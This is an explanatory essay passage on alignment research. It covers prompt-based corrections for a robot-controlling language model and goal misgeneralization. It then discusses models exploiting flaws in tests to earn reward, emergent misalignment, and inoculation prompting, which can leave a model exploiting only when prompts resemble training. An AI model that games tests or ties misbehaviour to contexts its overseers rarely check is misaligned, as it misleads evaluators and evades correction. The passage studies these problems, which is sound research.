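General-purpose language models have already learned from large amounts of text what words such as "butter" mean. Guo and colleagues tested one such model, GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a robot by writing target positions, while another program carried out the movements.

The researchers couldn't retrain GPT-6 Astra, so they put corrections into its instructions. Whenever a human operator took over, the next prompt included the model's last output and the robot's position at the start and end of the correction. A given kind of failure often largely disappeared after two or three corrections. In a simulated task of putting a mug in a microwave, success rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. The method is less suited to delicate movements that need constant adjustment, because the model is slow and gives only occasional targets.

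This shows that a model can use a written correction without further training. The test scenes differed in camera position and the robot's starting pose but not in the task, so the result doesn't show that the model would avoid the mistake with the groceries. Testing that would require changing the request while keeping the scene the same.

Language models can also help designers look for separating situations. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, have a language model analyse an agent's policy during training and identify situations where it might fail. They run the agent in those situations and train a reward model on the language model's preferences about the agent's behaviour. The designers then don't have to guess every proxy task. But the language model has to identify the right situations, and a reward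 model trained on its preferences can be wrong in the same ways as one trained on people's.

### Permission to exploit a flaw

Language models trained by reinforcement learning generally follow instructions, but their rewards can still be ambiguous. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes some tests, and it finds a flaw that lets it pass them without solving the problem. The reward is misspecified, because it reinforces the exploit. It is also ambiguous, because "use this flaw", "do whatever raises the score" and "ignore what the user wants" all lead to the same rewarded action here but could lead to different actions in other situations.

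More worryingly, training a model on a narrow kind of misbehaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a paper on this problem, cites earlier work in which learning to exploit flaws in harmless tasks led language models to misbehave in other ways.

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to change what the model learns without changing the reward. During training, the developers tell the model that the exploit is allowed, or even ask for it. The model still uses the exploit and earns the same reward, but its action is now also consistent with following instructions.

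A calculation with invented figures shows why this might help. Suppose an observer thinks a model is 90% likely to care about what its users want and 10% likely not to. Without permission, a model that cares uses the exploit 5% of the time and one that doesn't care uses it 90% of the time. If the observer sees the exploit, the probability that the model doesn't care rises to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%.

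If both kinds of model use the exploit 90% of the time when they have permission, seeing the exploit leaves the probability of a bad disposition at 10%. The exploit is similarly weak evidence in training when the instructions allow it, although training a network isn't the same as updating an observer's beliefs. Another work cited in *Conditional misalignment* reports that instructing language models to misbehave during training improved their alignment when tested.

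The permission creates a new ambiguity, however, if it appears in every training episode. At least three rules then fit the rewards equally well.

| What the model might learn | Training prompt with permission | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that resembles training but gives no permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use exploits only when allowed | exploits | doesn't exploit | doesn't exploit |
| Use exploits everywhere | exploits | exploits | exploits |
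| Use exploits when the prompt resembles training | exploits | doesn't exploit | exploits |

A test with ordinary prompts would catch the second rule but not the third. *Conditional misalignment* argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers in this way. In a February 2026 blog post that the paper cites, Maxime Riché and a co-author writing as nielsrolf argue that such conditional behaviour confounds inoculation experiments. A model may seem to have learned a better lesson when it has only tied the bad behaviour to a certain kind of prompt.

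Calling this causal confusion is an interpretation. The spurious feature would be the general look of the training prompt, which appeared alongside permission but did not grant it. The search agent that reacted to a pair of empty answer tags made a similar mistake. Further training on ordinary prompts might not remove the tendency, since the model would rarely show it on those prompts, and Brown and Young found that their maze agents kept goals from an earlier stage of training.

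Developers could adapt the remedy that worked for Xing and colleagues' robot by varying the permission while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. In half the episodes, the prompt would forbid the exploit, and using it would earn nothing. The model could then earn full reward only by taking into account whether the prompt allowed the exploit. But this requires a program that can detect the exploit, and developers who had one could stop rewarding the exploit altogether. Inoculation is most useful for flaws that developers can't reliably detect, and for those flaws they can't easily train the model to distinguish prompts that give permission from prompts that don't.
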